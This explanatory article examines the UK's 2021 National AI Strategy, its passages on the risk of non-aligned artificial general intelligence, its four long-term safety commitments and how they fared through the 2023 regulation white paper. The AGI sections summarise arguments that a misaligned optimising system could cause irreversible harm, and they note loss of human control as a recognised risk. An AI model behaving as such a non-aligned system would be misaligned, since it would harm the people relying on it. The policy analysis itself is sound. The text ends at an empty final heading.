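# The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and its statement on the risk of artificial general intelligence

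## What was the National AI Strategy, and what did its three pillars promise?

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI), the country's first. Ministers laid it before Parliament on 22 September 2021 as Command Paper 525. The forewords are by Nadine Dorries, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Kwasi Kwarteng, then Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The Office for AI, a joint unit of their two departments, wrote the document and took responsibility for delivering it. The opening page sets the aim of making Britain "a global AI superpower", although the executive summary describes the country as one already.

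Most of the strategy concerns skills, research, business adoption and regulation. Two short passages concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. The Office for AI did not define AGI, but it defined AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims or behaviour and what people intend or value, and a "non-aligned" system lacks that match. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind today's chatbots are examples. The term "foundation model" does not appear in the strategy, but it became central to British AI policy within two years. A white paper is a government document that sets out proposed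 policy, often before legislation.

### From an industry review to a national strategy

The strategy originated in a 2017 review of how to grow the British AI industry. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech, led the review at the government's request. It made 18 recommendations, according to the UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Pesenti reduced them to three needs: better access to data, more people with AI skills, and wider use of AI.

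Ministers responded in April 2018 with the *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement between the UK government, companies and universities. The usual figure of nearly £1 billion for the deal includes contributions from industry and academia as well as public money, and not all of it was new. Of the total of "up to £0.95 billion", up to £603 million was newly allocated and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The deal also set up three bodies that mattered later: the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (an expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI), and the AI Council, an independent advisory committee with members from business, universities and the public sector.

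In January 2021 the UK AI Council published its *AI Roadmap*. The council mainly asked for a national strategy, and made 16 recommendations to inform it, on research, skills, data, public trust and adoption. It wanted ministers to "double down" on their existing investments and to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. It also noted that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its AI strategy up to 2025, and France €1.5 billion up to 2022.

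The government agreed to the request within about two months. In March 2021, Oliver Dowden, Dorries's predecessor, announced in the UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* that the government would publish a strategy that year and consider the council's recommendations in writing it. It seems to have done so. That autumn, the University of Birmingham's commentary *The National AI Strategy* found that the earlier recommendations had "mostly made it intact into the strategy" and that the result felt more community-driven than political. Given these origins, the strategy was always likely to be mainly about growth.

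### The assumptions and the pillars

The strategy rests on three assumptions about the coming decade. First, progress in AI would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance, and countries would compete hard for all four. Second, AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, but its benefits would not reach every region and sector unless the government acted. Third, regulation would have to keep pace with a rapidly changing technology. The strategy matches these assumptions with three "pillars", or groups of actions, which cover investment, adoption and governance respectively.

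The investment pillar is the longest, with twelve actions. On skills, the UK government cited research in which 69% of vacancies in AI and data science were hard to fill. It responded largely by continuing existing schemes, such as the Turing fellowships for leading researchers, the doctoral training centres and the master's conversion courses. It also added work on what ordinary employees need to know to use AI in their jobs. New visa routes would bring in talent from abroad. One would admit graduates of top universities without a job offer, and another would let fast-growing companies recruit skilled staff through a quicker process. Ministers had already announced these routes in an earlier innovation strategy.

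The government promised a policy framework on its own role in making data more widely available, and said it would consider which public datasets could help people build useful AI. An official report had suggested that the UK lagged behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany in computing power, so the Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would review how much capacity the country needed. Karine Perset, head of the AI Policy Observatory at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, told Tech Monitor that the United States was the only other country to have addressed computing capacity in its national strategy.

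The main new initiative in this pillar was a National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which UKRI would run across all its research councils. It would fund work on new AI techniques and on making AI trustworthy, back high-risk ideas, and train and recruit researchers. It would also link regional centres into a network around the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and help companies adopt the programme's results. The strategy gives no budget for it. The remaining actions included reviewing the semiconductor sector, reporting on funding for AI companies, including AI provisions in trade deals, and screening foreign investment under the National Security and Investment Act.

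The adoption pillar has seven actions and starts from the finding that 27% of British organisations had put AI to use, 38% were planning or piloting it, and 33% had no plans to use it. The Office for AI and UKRI would launch a joint programme for sectors that used little AI but stood to gain from it. The UK government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, gave energy and farming as examples. The National Health Service's AI Lab would draft a strategy for health and social care up to 2030. The Ministry of Defence would publish its own AI strategy and set up a Defence AI Centre.

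Officials would also build an open repository of problems for AI developers to work on. They reasoned that shared datasets and contests such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, had driven much of the field's recent progress, so well-chosen problems might steer developers towards public goals such as cutting carbon emissions. A less concrete "action" in the pillar is to ensure that AI policy supports the government's wider ambition for strategic advantage in science and technology.

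Wim Naudé, an economist at University College Cork, questioned who would gain from such plans. He told Tech Monitor that large technology companies already had the data, skills and infrastructure, while a small business would not hire three people with doctorates to work on data it did not have. Perset shared the concern and pointed to Spain, which reserved public AI research funding for consortia that included a small local firm and a public institution. The British adoption programme was meant to bring small firms and AI developers together, but the strategy attached no comparable condition to research funding.

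The last pillar, governance, had ten actions. The most important was a white paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022. The strategy also included two softer tools, assurance and technical standards. Assurance means the audits, certificates and impact assessments that let outsiders check whether a system is safe, fair and reliable. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would publish a roadmap for building a market in these services. Technical standards are mostly voluntary specifications that industry agrees in international bodies. The government would pilot an AI Standards Hub to give the UK more influence in those bodies. Perset called this choice "quite prescient" because she expected the bodies to make many of the decisions about how AI systems get built.

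The government promised to set a standard for algorithmic transparency across departments, issue new guidance on AI ethics and safety for public servants, and explain how the Ministry of Defence would develop and use AI. It also promised to keep working on international rules through bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The pillar's final two actions, on long-term safety and catastrophic risks, accompany the passages on AGI.

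### The timetable and the money

A summary table near the front of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) groups the promises into those for the next three months, the next six months, and the next twelve months "and beyond". The middle period is six months in the PDF but six to twelve months in the HTML version, which affects whether a promise counts as late. The table has 39 entries, while the three pillars list 29 actions. For example, a consultation on copyright and patents appears in the table but not among the seven adoption actions.

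The near-term promises were modest. Seven of the ten actions listed for the first three months were to publish a document, open a consultation or start discussing a draft. The research programme, the lead item in the press release, was in the group with the longest timescale, along with the joint programme for sectors that used little AI.

The strategy came with hardly any new money. The government had already invested the more than £2.3 billion cited at the launch, in AI spending since 2014. That sum included £250 million for the NHS AI Lab, £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles, over £372 million invested in AI companies through the state-owned British Business Bank, £172 million for the Hartree centre for high-performance computing, up to £100 million for doctoral training and over £46 million for the Turing fellowships. These items total about £1.2 billion, and the strategy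 does not itemise the rest.

A University of Birmingham commentary noted that the strategy announced no new investments and left an impression of "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". At the Conservative Party conference in October, the Chancellor announced funding for 2,000 more master's scholarships and said the number of awards for leading AI researchers would double. Larger sums had to wait for that autumn's Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets. On the strategy's launch day, the CBI (2021), the employers' organisation, had called the review a chance to "match rhetoric with action".

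Ministers also left the means of measuring success for later. The strategy's three goals are significant growth in AI discoveries made and exploited in the UK, the highest possible economic gain from AI, and the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system of governance, but none has a numerical target. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport told Parliament in its statement, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), that the Office for AI would publish a plan for execution and monitoring. In the strategy itself, the government also promised quantitative indicators at regular intervals so that the public could hold it to account.

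### The regulatory question

The strategy raised the question of how to regulate AI but deferred the answer. Since 2018, British policy had been to have no general law on AI. Ministers set out that position in June 2018 in the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018), their response to a House of Lords committee. They agreed with the Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The Financial Conduct Authority therefore dealt with AI in banking and the medicines regulator with AI in medical products, while bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection, covered issues that cut across sectors.

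The UK government still saw good reasons for this in 2021. Many harms from AI are older harms in a new form, such as discrimination in lending, and it is hard to say where the AI part of a system begins. A general law could not cover so many different uses in enough detail. Regulators were already responding, and could do so faster than Parliament could agree on rules for everyone. AI was also arriving together with other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, so its separate effect was often hard to identify.

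But the Office for AI also listed four problems with the policy. Regulators might impose inconsistent or contradictory demands, making it harder to use one product across several sectors. Their remits overlapped, so it was unclear who was responsible and some issues could be missed. The debate might focus too narrowly on existing general frameworks, especially data protection, when the risks of AI were much broader. International bodies were also writing their own rules and standards, which could overtake any national effort to be consistent.

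The white paper would test the 2018 position against these options:

1. remove some existing regulation where there was evidence that it held back innovation without need;
2. keep the sector-based approach and give individual regulators the freedom to work flexibly within their remits;
3. add principles or rules specific to AI that apply across sectors, to supplement the work of individual regulators.

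The options can be combined, and they address the four problems to very different degrees. Cutting regulation might remove some contradictory demands, but it would do nothing about a harm that no regulator is responsible for. Keeping the sector approach would depend on regulators coordinating among themselves, and the main forum for that was new and voluntary and had four members. Common principles would address inconsistency most directly, but they would require rules for AI itself, which the 2018 policy had avoided. The strategy accepted that regulators might need more staff, more expertise and better coordination whichever option ministers chose. The options did not include a single new regulator for AI, although the Office for AI left room to consider others before the white paper came out.

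## What did it say about AGI, and what did it commit the government to do?

### "The longer term"

The strategy first discusses AGI on pages 17 and 18, in four paragraphs under the heading "The longer term". The passage opens with a warning about forecasts. It notes that since the 1950s, bursts of enthusiasm for AI had given way to "AI winters", when interest fell because the promised breakthroughs always remained "about 20 years away". The strategy then concedes that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but adds that worries about AI safety and "non-human-aligned systems" are not confined to "the fringes of the field".

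The government gave priority to the economic and social effects of existing systems, but it also took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, to treat AGI and "more general AI" as serious possibilities, and to "actively direct" AI towards peaceful ends that match what people value. A few analysts can watch a technology, and taking a possibility seriously requires no action until someone has to make a decision. Directing a technology is harder because it means changing what companies and researchers build, and the passage describes no way to do that.

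The phrase "more general AI" broadened the statement to include systems that can do many kinds of task but don't match people at most of them. A minister who thought AGI impossible could therefore still have agreed to the statement.

According to the strategy, full AGI would transform "almost every aspect of life", but AI could cause difficulties much sooner and could, "long before any system 'wakes up'", change the world as much as the car or the internet had. The government accepted a responsibility to consider both "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and the threats that already existed from dual-use technology, which has peaceful uses but can also be used to cause harm. The Office for AI gave no date or probability for AGI and left any explanation of how it might go wrong to the notes. It also asked nothing of the companies building AI.

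### What the notes cite

The UK government's web version of the strategy lists three sources for the passage. The note on "non-human-aligned systems" cites *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a magazine article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The article defends *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, against Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

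Part of the disagreement was about surveys. Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% had said it was more than 25 years away, which he took to mean that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. He and Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close, and that nobody would ignore a catastrophic risk from climate change because it was 25 years off. Bostrom had also asked the 100 most cited AI researchers the more relevant question, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or very badly for humanity.

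Dafoe and Russell also explained why such a system could be dangerous, which the strategy does not. They argued that the danger comes from using an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results may be unpredictable and irreversible even if the machine never becomes conscious or malevolent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960, and they considered it still unsolved. The strategy's remark about a system that "wakes up" fits badly with this account because it makes consciousness sound like the threshold that matters. The warning about failed forecasts fits better, although Dafoe and Russell pointed out that confident denials fail too. In September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than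 24 hours later.

The second source, cited for the claim about "the fringes of the field", is Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wrote or co-wrote two of the three works. They show that a leading researcher was concerned, but the survey in the 2016 article is better evidence of how many shared the concern.

The last source, GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, is an odd choice. The signals intelligence agency published it earlier in 2021 to discuss the ethics of using AI in its own work, including bias, privacy and keeping human analysts in charge of decisions. The Office for AI cited it for the aim of steering AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", and it is relevant to that aim. But GCHQ was dismissive of general intelligence. It gave as examples HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the murderous robot in *Ex Machina*, and called such machines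 "firmly the stuff of science fiction". It wrote that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would "certainly not" create computers that could truly replace humans.

The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, since GCHQ was discussing what engineers could build soon and the Office for AI was discussing a possibility with no date. But within the same year, GCHQ had referred to science fiction to dismiss the subject of AGI, while the Office for AI had used it to introduce the subject. The UK government had clearly not settled on a common view, so the "firm stance" looks more like the position of the strategy's drafters than established doctrine.

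The strategy was probably not the first official text to address the risk of AGI. Etzioni wrote in his November 2016 reply to Dafoe and Russell that a White House report on AI had already eased some of the concern about how the media had presented Bostrom's work. If the British strategy was unusual, it was for its tone and the actions that accompanied it.

### The commitments on page 60

Those actions accompany the second passage, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", at the end of the governance pillar. People usually quote its first sentence, in which the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which would change Britain and the world in unforeseeable ways. This goes further than the earlier passage, where the government took seriously only the possibility of AGI.

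The next sentence covers risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. The government wanted to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". In the second phrase, the government acknowledged that an AI system could be dangerous even if nobody meant to misuse it, which is the central worry about alignment.

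Four commitments bear directly on long-term safety.

| Commitment | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Establish "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" to raise the government's awareness of AI safety | None given | Six months in the PDF (March 2022), six to twelve months in the web version (September 2022 at the latest) |
| Coordinate work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks" | Office for AI | None given |
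| Take a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" | "The government" | None given |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | None given | Twelve months "and beyond" |

Where the text gives no owner, the Office for AI was presumably responsible by default.

Horizon scanning means systematically watching for technical developments and risks that may need a policy response. The government promised to establish "functions", so a single report would not have fulfilled the promise. A fair test is whether, by the deadline, a team had the staff and remit to look several years ahead at AI safety, and whether its findings reached people who could act on them. Of the four promises, this is the only one that anyone could have called late within a year.

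Delivery of the cross-government assessment is harder to judge. The Office for AI said the work would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. A written assessment of long-term risks, shared between departments and backed by findings on both points, would count as delivery. A series of meetings would arguably satisfy the word "coordinate" but would not produce an accurate assessment. Of the assessment and the horizon scanning, only the assessment appears among the governance pillar's ten actions, and only the horizon scanning appears in the summary table. They may be the same piece of work described in two ways, in which case one small team could have fulfilled both commitments.

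The promise to monitor AI progress more closely is a sentence in the body of the strategy, not an item in either list, and the government said only that it "will work to" do so. To show that monitoring had become more precise and timely, officials would have needed a record of how they monitored AI before, followed by regular measurements of, for example, what the leading systems could do and how much computing power had gone into training them. The quantitative indicators promised elsewhere in the strategy covered the government's own progress and AI's effects on the economy and society, so they would not necessarily have shown this.

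The strategy words its commitment on catastrophic risks in two ways. The summary table says the government will "understand what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", while the list of ten actions says it will "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The second wording leaves out advancing AI and is not limited to public sector actions, so it could cover rules for private companies. It is also more ambitious, because mitigating a risk accepts that some of it will remain. Both wordings commit the government only to understanding what could be done. A documented programme of work with outside researchers that gave ministers a set of options would have met either one, even if ministers adopted none of the options. The Office for AI did not define "catastrophic", and neither wording mentions AGI, so work on AI-assisted cyberattacks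 alone could have qualified.

The government also said that its forthcoming National Resilience Strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies, and that the Ministry of Defence would set out how it develops and uses AI. Central government would work with the national security agencies to "consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The only legal power the passage mentioned was the National Security and Investment Act, which the government would use against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The Act lets ministers intervene in who acquires a technology, but not in how a British laboratory trains or tests a system it already owns.

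Nearly all the actions on the list would have helped the government learn more. The only one that served the earlier aim of actively directing the technology was a general commitment to support "safe and ethical development".

### Did the government promise safety research?

Some of the strategy's admirers thought it did commit the government to action. Two of them issued a joint statement soon after the launch: Toby Ord, a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both institutes studied threats to humanity's survival. The statement listed "important commitments" on horizon scanning, progress monitoring, AI safety research and more computing capacity for academics.

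The first two items are in the text, but the third is a generous reading of it. On page 60, the UK government wrote that the National AI Research and Innovation Programme's "emphasis on AI theory will support safety". The programme has five aims, and the one closest to the subject covers low-power AI, difficult kinds of data, interaction between people and AI, reasoning, and the mathematical foundations of the field. It also covers work to overcome the limits on how "responsible" and "trustworthy" current systems are. None of the five aims mentions alignment or safety. The programme's introduction mentions AI safety once, in a list of things that had emerged over the previous decade.

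A mathematical theory of why trained systems behave as they do might let researchers guarantee that a system would never behave in certain ways. But the same theory could help them build more powerful systems, and much safety work consists of experiments on existing models rather than theory. A real commitment to safety research would have included a call for safety proposals, dedicated money or funded posts. The strategy's account of the programme has none of these, so UKRI could have done everything the text required without spending anything on alignment.

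The summary table also doesn't fully support the fourth item on their list, because in it the government promises a review of the country's computing needs but no new machines.

Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh commended the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage unprecedented risks, which they called "a leadership position". That is fair praise for a declaration. They also identified its weak point, writing that the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding" in the Spending Review, and they offered their institutes' help.

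### Surprise, silence and criticism

The passages pleasantly surprised supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats advanced AI as a major risk. Some had not expected a government to name AGI safety and catastrophic risks, or to write about them so competently.

Other readers paid little attention to the strategy's statement on AGI. Tech Monitor's launch report does not mention AGI. Neither does *UK’s roadmap to AI supremacy* (Kaushik, 2021), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, though it lists the cross-government assessment of long-term safety as one task among many.

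The critics had other complaints. In *Military applications at centre of Britain’s plans to be AI superpower* (2021), the campaign group Drone Wars UK objected that the strategy emphasised support for industry but left open how the government would regulate AI and manage its risks and harms. It also disliked the government's plans for personal data, which in its view treated people like oil, a commodity to extract for profit. Wim Naudé, the Cork economist, told Tech Monitor that national AI strategies were "all unashamedly optimistic" and never admitted the loss of privacy involved. He considered current AI a "glorified regression technique", useful at the margin, and cited a survey of 800,000 American companies in which only 3% used it. He wanted governments to fund basic research into the brain and the nature of intelligence instead. His view gives little reason to fear AGI from existing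 methods, though he did not raise the point himself.

No prominent critic in 2021 seems to have attacked the AGI passages as a distraction from present harms, though Etzioni had already made parts of that argument against Bostrom. He had argued that superintelligence was too far off to foresee and that gloomy predictions overlooked AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. A critic of the strategy could have added that officials have limited time, and that working on hypothetical machines leaves them less of it to address discrimination or surveillance by real ones. Dafoe and Russell had answered the point about benefits by comparing AI to nuclear power, where the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason for engineers to stop studying meltdowns. The objection about limited time is harder to answer in general, but it has little force against this strategy, which put existing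 systems first and gave AGI two short passages and no budget.

The complaint from Drone Wars UK is more damaging because it does not depend on how likely AGI is. The government had announced a firm stance on a distant risk while postponing its decision on how to regulate the AI already in use. In both cases it had stated an intention and put off deciding how to carry it out. Much of the strategy follows this pattern, and it is better understood as a signal of Britain's economic and geopolitical ambitions than as a plan for governing AI.

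### Who argued for the wording?

The Office for AI published the strategy, but no public record seems to show who drafted the AGI passages or who persuaded ministers to accept them. A group of researchers on extreme risks is usually suggested. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), published on 2 June 2021, less than four months before the strategy, set out how the UK could become more resilient to such risks. Its publisher was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose chief executive was Angus Mercer, and several of its eleven authors came from the same Oxford and Cambridge institutes as Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the report as containing "costed, actionable recommendations" on AI and other subjects.

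According to their biographies in *Future Proof*, Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, and Mercer had been a policy adviser in a Secretary of State's office. Some sympathisers later cited the strategy's AGI section as proof that *Future Proof* had influenced policy at the highest levels.

That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. None of the 54 notes in the UK government's web version cites *Future Proof*, and for AGI the drafters cited Russell, Dafoe and GCHQ. In the acknowledgements, the government credited the AI Council with the "central role in gathering evidence" and mentioned a survey the council had run with the Alan Turing Institute. The council was already interested in the long term, having asked ministers that January to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. Dame Wendy Hall, who had co-led the 2017 review,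 told Computer Weekly in 2023 that "with the Office for AI we developed the 2021 strategy", apparently speaking for the council. Her remark was about the whole strategy, so it doesn't show whether the lines on AGI came from the council, from officials who had read Russell, or from the researchers who praised them afterwards.

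## What happened to the safety commitments, and how did the 2023 white paper follow?

The government first reported on the strategy's progress on 18 July 2022, ten months after the launch, in its *AI Action Plan* (a different document from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025). The plan lists what departments had done under each pillar. On governance, officials had published the algorithmic transparency standard and the assurance roadmap and announced the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, while the Ministry of Defence had produced its AI strategy and launched its Defence AI Centre. But the plan contains nothing about AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risk. It uses the word "safety" only in relation to matters such as medical devices, self-driving vehicles and military systems.

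The plan had room to report that the tax authority had "begun developing" an AI strategy and that a farm payments agency was updating a crop map of England, so it could have mentioned even a modest start on long-term safety. The horizon scanning was also overdue by the deadline in the strategy's PDF, though not yet by the one in the web version. The plan also doesn't name the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, whose work on AI theory was supposed to support safety.

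Officials may still have acted on the safety commitments. Some of the work was to involve the national security agencies, which publish little, and ministers may have wanted the white paper to focus on growth. But any safety team must have been small. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to a later consultation, puts the science department's whole AI team at around 20 people in February 2023. That figure excludes other departments, but those 20 people presumably also worked on regulation, skills and business adoption.

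The UK government promised to update the Action Plan every year and to develop metrics, starting with baseline data on the size of the AI sector. In September 2026 the plan's government web page still listed only the original publication in its update history. Some economic figures did appear, and by February 2024 ministers could put the industry at over 50,000 jobs and £3.7 billion a year. But these figures did not measure how capable AI systems were becoming, which was the subject of the 2021 promise of "more precise and timely" monitoring.

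### Computing power: a promise that led to money

Computing capacity fared much better. The UK government had committed in the strategy only to publishing a review of the country's needs. According to the Action Plan, the digital department had since launched that review, called Future of Compute, and its recommendations were to form the basis of a long-term plan. The Alan Turing Institute had led a study of what AI research required, as evidence for the review. The Treasury had also announced that tax relief for research would cover data and cloud computing costs.

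In March 2023, eighteen months after the strategy, the government announced £900 million to establish an AI Research Resource and develop an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. Michelle Donelan, the new Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, cited the funding in her foreword to the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). By February 2024, the government put its 2023 commitments to public supercomputers at over £1.5 billion, although these were still commitments to build.

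The order of events is consistent with the computing promise having led directly to the funding, though large language models had by then given ministers another reason to spend. Donelan described the supercomputer as "capable of running large AI models". The government had also moved towards the extra computing for academics that Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had read into the strategy. Unlike the safety promises, the computing promise named the bodies responsible, required a document that people could check for, and served the growth agenda that ministers cared about most.

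### A white paper a year late

The white paper was due in early 2022. On 18 July 2022, the same day as the Action Plan, ministers issued a preliminary policy paper instead and postponed the white paper to the end of the year. It came out on 29 March 2023, about a year late.

The UK government's 2022 policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, outlined most of the approach in the 2023 white paper. Existing regulators would apply six common principles without any new law, and they would try guidance and voluntary measures first. Ministers described AI by its "adaptiveness", because systems learn from data in ways that are hard to explain, and its "autonomy", because they can act without a person's continuing control. They rejected a fixed definition like the one in the European Union's draft legislation.

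The paper also told regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" rather than hypothetical ones. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the strategy's passages on AGI, because the risks of a system nobody has built are hypothetical. The two positions are compatible only if central government monitors long-term risks while regulators deal with present ones. Near the end of the paper, the UK government suggested such a division, writing that it would need to consider how to ensure "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function" for immediate and long-term risks. When the Action Plan was published, then, ministers were still considering how to set up something very similar to what they had promised ten months earlier.

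The July 2022 paper used a language model as one of its two illustrative cases, alongside a self-driving car. OpenAI released ChatGPT about midway through the eight months between that paper and the March 2023 white paper, which had a separate section on foundation models.

### Five principles and no new law

In the white paper, the UK government merged two of the six draft principles and asked regulators to apply the resulting five:

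- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how a system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
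- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress:** where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Regulators would apply the principles to uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. A chatbot that handles complaints for an online clothes shop would face lighter demands than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own sector. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators.

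The 2023 white paper adopted the mildest form of the strategy's third option, common principles across sectors. This approach rested on the second option, which left regulators free to act within their remits. The first option, cutting regulation, remained only as an aim of removing barriers to innovation. The white paper thus preserved most of the 2018 policy. Britain now had principles specific to AI, but companies had to obey them only where a regulator could enforce them under existing law.

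Ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action. The government reserved the right to drop the plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked.

### The central functions and AGI

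The white paper lists seven "central functions" that central government would run at first: monitoring whether the framework works, helping regulators apply the principles consistently, assessing risks across the economy, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, horizon scanning, and keeping British rules compatible with those abroad. An independent body might take them over later.

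The 2023 white paper mentions AGI in a box about the risk assessment function. The government said that many AI risks fall outside any one regulator's remit and that a central team could monitor future ones. The team would also watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, of which the government named two, existential risks from AGI and threats to biosecurity from AI. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects.

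The white paper's wording is blunter than the 2021 strategy's about how bad the outcome might be. The strategy's AGI passages had referred to "extreme" and "catastrophic" risks and to unforeseeable changes. But the white paper also called the risk improbable, which the strategy had not done, and gave no estimate or source for that judgement. It dropped the "firm stance", the aim of actively directing the technology, and the term "non-aligned". Without that term, it gave no hint of why AGI might be dangerous. The next paragraph of the box says that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

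In 2021 the government said it took the risk of AGI seriously. The 2023 white paper gave AGI less prominence, but under its plans a particular team would have to monitor the risk and would have a register to record it in. That arrangement is more useful in practice than the 2021 statement, provided that the team exists. The table follows the four commitments of 2021 through the next two documents.

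| Commitment of 2021 | White paper, March 2023 | Consultation response, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning on AI safety | A central function to watch trends and opportunities and help find new risks | Still in the future tense: it "will extend" the risk assessment work |
| Assessment of long-term safety and risks | A central risk function with an economy-wide register | A new risk team in place; consultation on the register planned for 2024 |
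| Closer monitoring of AI progress | Computing power used in training suggested as a measure | Government tests of advanced models under way at the new AI Safety Institute |
| Work on catastrophic risks | Existential risks from AGI among those to monitor | A published paper on the risks of the most advanced AI; loss of human control recognised as a category of risk |

The first two columns are closely similar, but the white paper does not present its functions as fulfilling the earlier promises. It cites the strategy for the general aim of regulating AI effectively while supporting innovation, whereas the UK government attributed the central functions to feedback on its 2022 policy paper. That paper had proposed only a small layer of coordination, and many of the more than 130 organisations and individuals who responded wanted more. Businesses in particular complained of a patchwork of rules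 with nobody in charge. This feedback explains why there was a central risk function, but not why AGI was on its list. The strategy may plausibly have influenced that choice, since the government had already accepted AGI as a legitimate subject.

The white paper also gives some indirect evidence about whether the safety commitments, which lack a record of delivery, were carried out. Ministers wrote that they had made "an initial assessment" of AI risks, so officials had done some of this work by March 2023. The examples they published were all near-term risks, including deepfake pornography, biased loan decisions and phishing emails. They credited individual regulators and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators, with existing horizon scanning work, but mentioned none by the Office for AI. If a horizon scanning team for AI safety had been running since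 2022, this would have been the natural place to mention it.

### Foundation models

The white paper treats foundation models more cautiously than its reference to extinction might suggest. The UK government acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how these models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. It also expected that no single regulator's remit would cover large language models. Yet it concluded that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" because this might stifle innovation and slow adoption. Instead, the monitoring and risk teams would make language models a core focus, while a new Foundation Model Taskforce would build British capability.

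The white paper does mention alignment, as something the developers of foundation models were already "exploring ways to embed". Ministers called it an important area of research and said they would need to work closely with researchers, but they committed no money or programme to it. Still, the government was now discussing alignment as a practical matter for existing products, whereas the 2021 strategy had tied it to a machine in the distant future.

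The most concrete proposal was to monitor the computing power used to train AI models. Computing power is much easier to measure and control than data or talent, and the UK government suggested that the law might one day require developers to report models above a certain size. It also recognised that monitoring computing power would reveal less about who had access to powerful models if development became increasingly open-source. The proposal was the first hint of how the government might carry out the closer monitoring of AI progress that it had promised in 2021.

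Half of those who answered the consultation's question on computing power thought it an inadequate basis for regulation, and some wanted officials to judge models by their capabilities and applications. In its response, the UK government agreed that the measure was imperfect but defended a limited role for it. Some controls may have to apply before anybody knows what a model can do, when its computing power is one of the few facts available to a regulator. The government's early analysis favoured thresholds that combined computing power with tests of capability in risky areas and could change with the technology. That seems right for a risk like AGI, because discovering a dangerous capability only after training could be too late.

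### The objections and the replies

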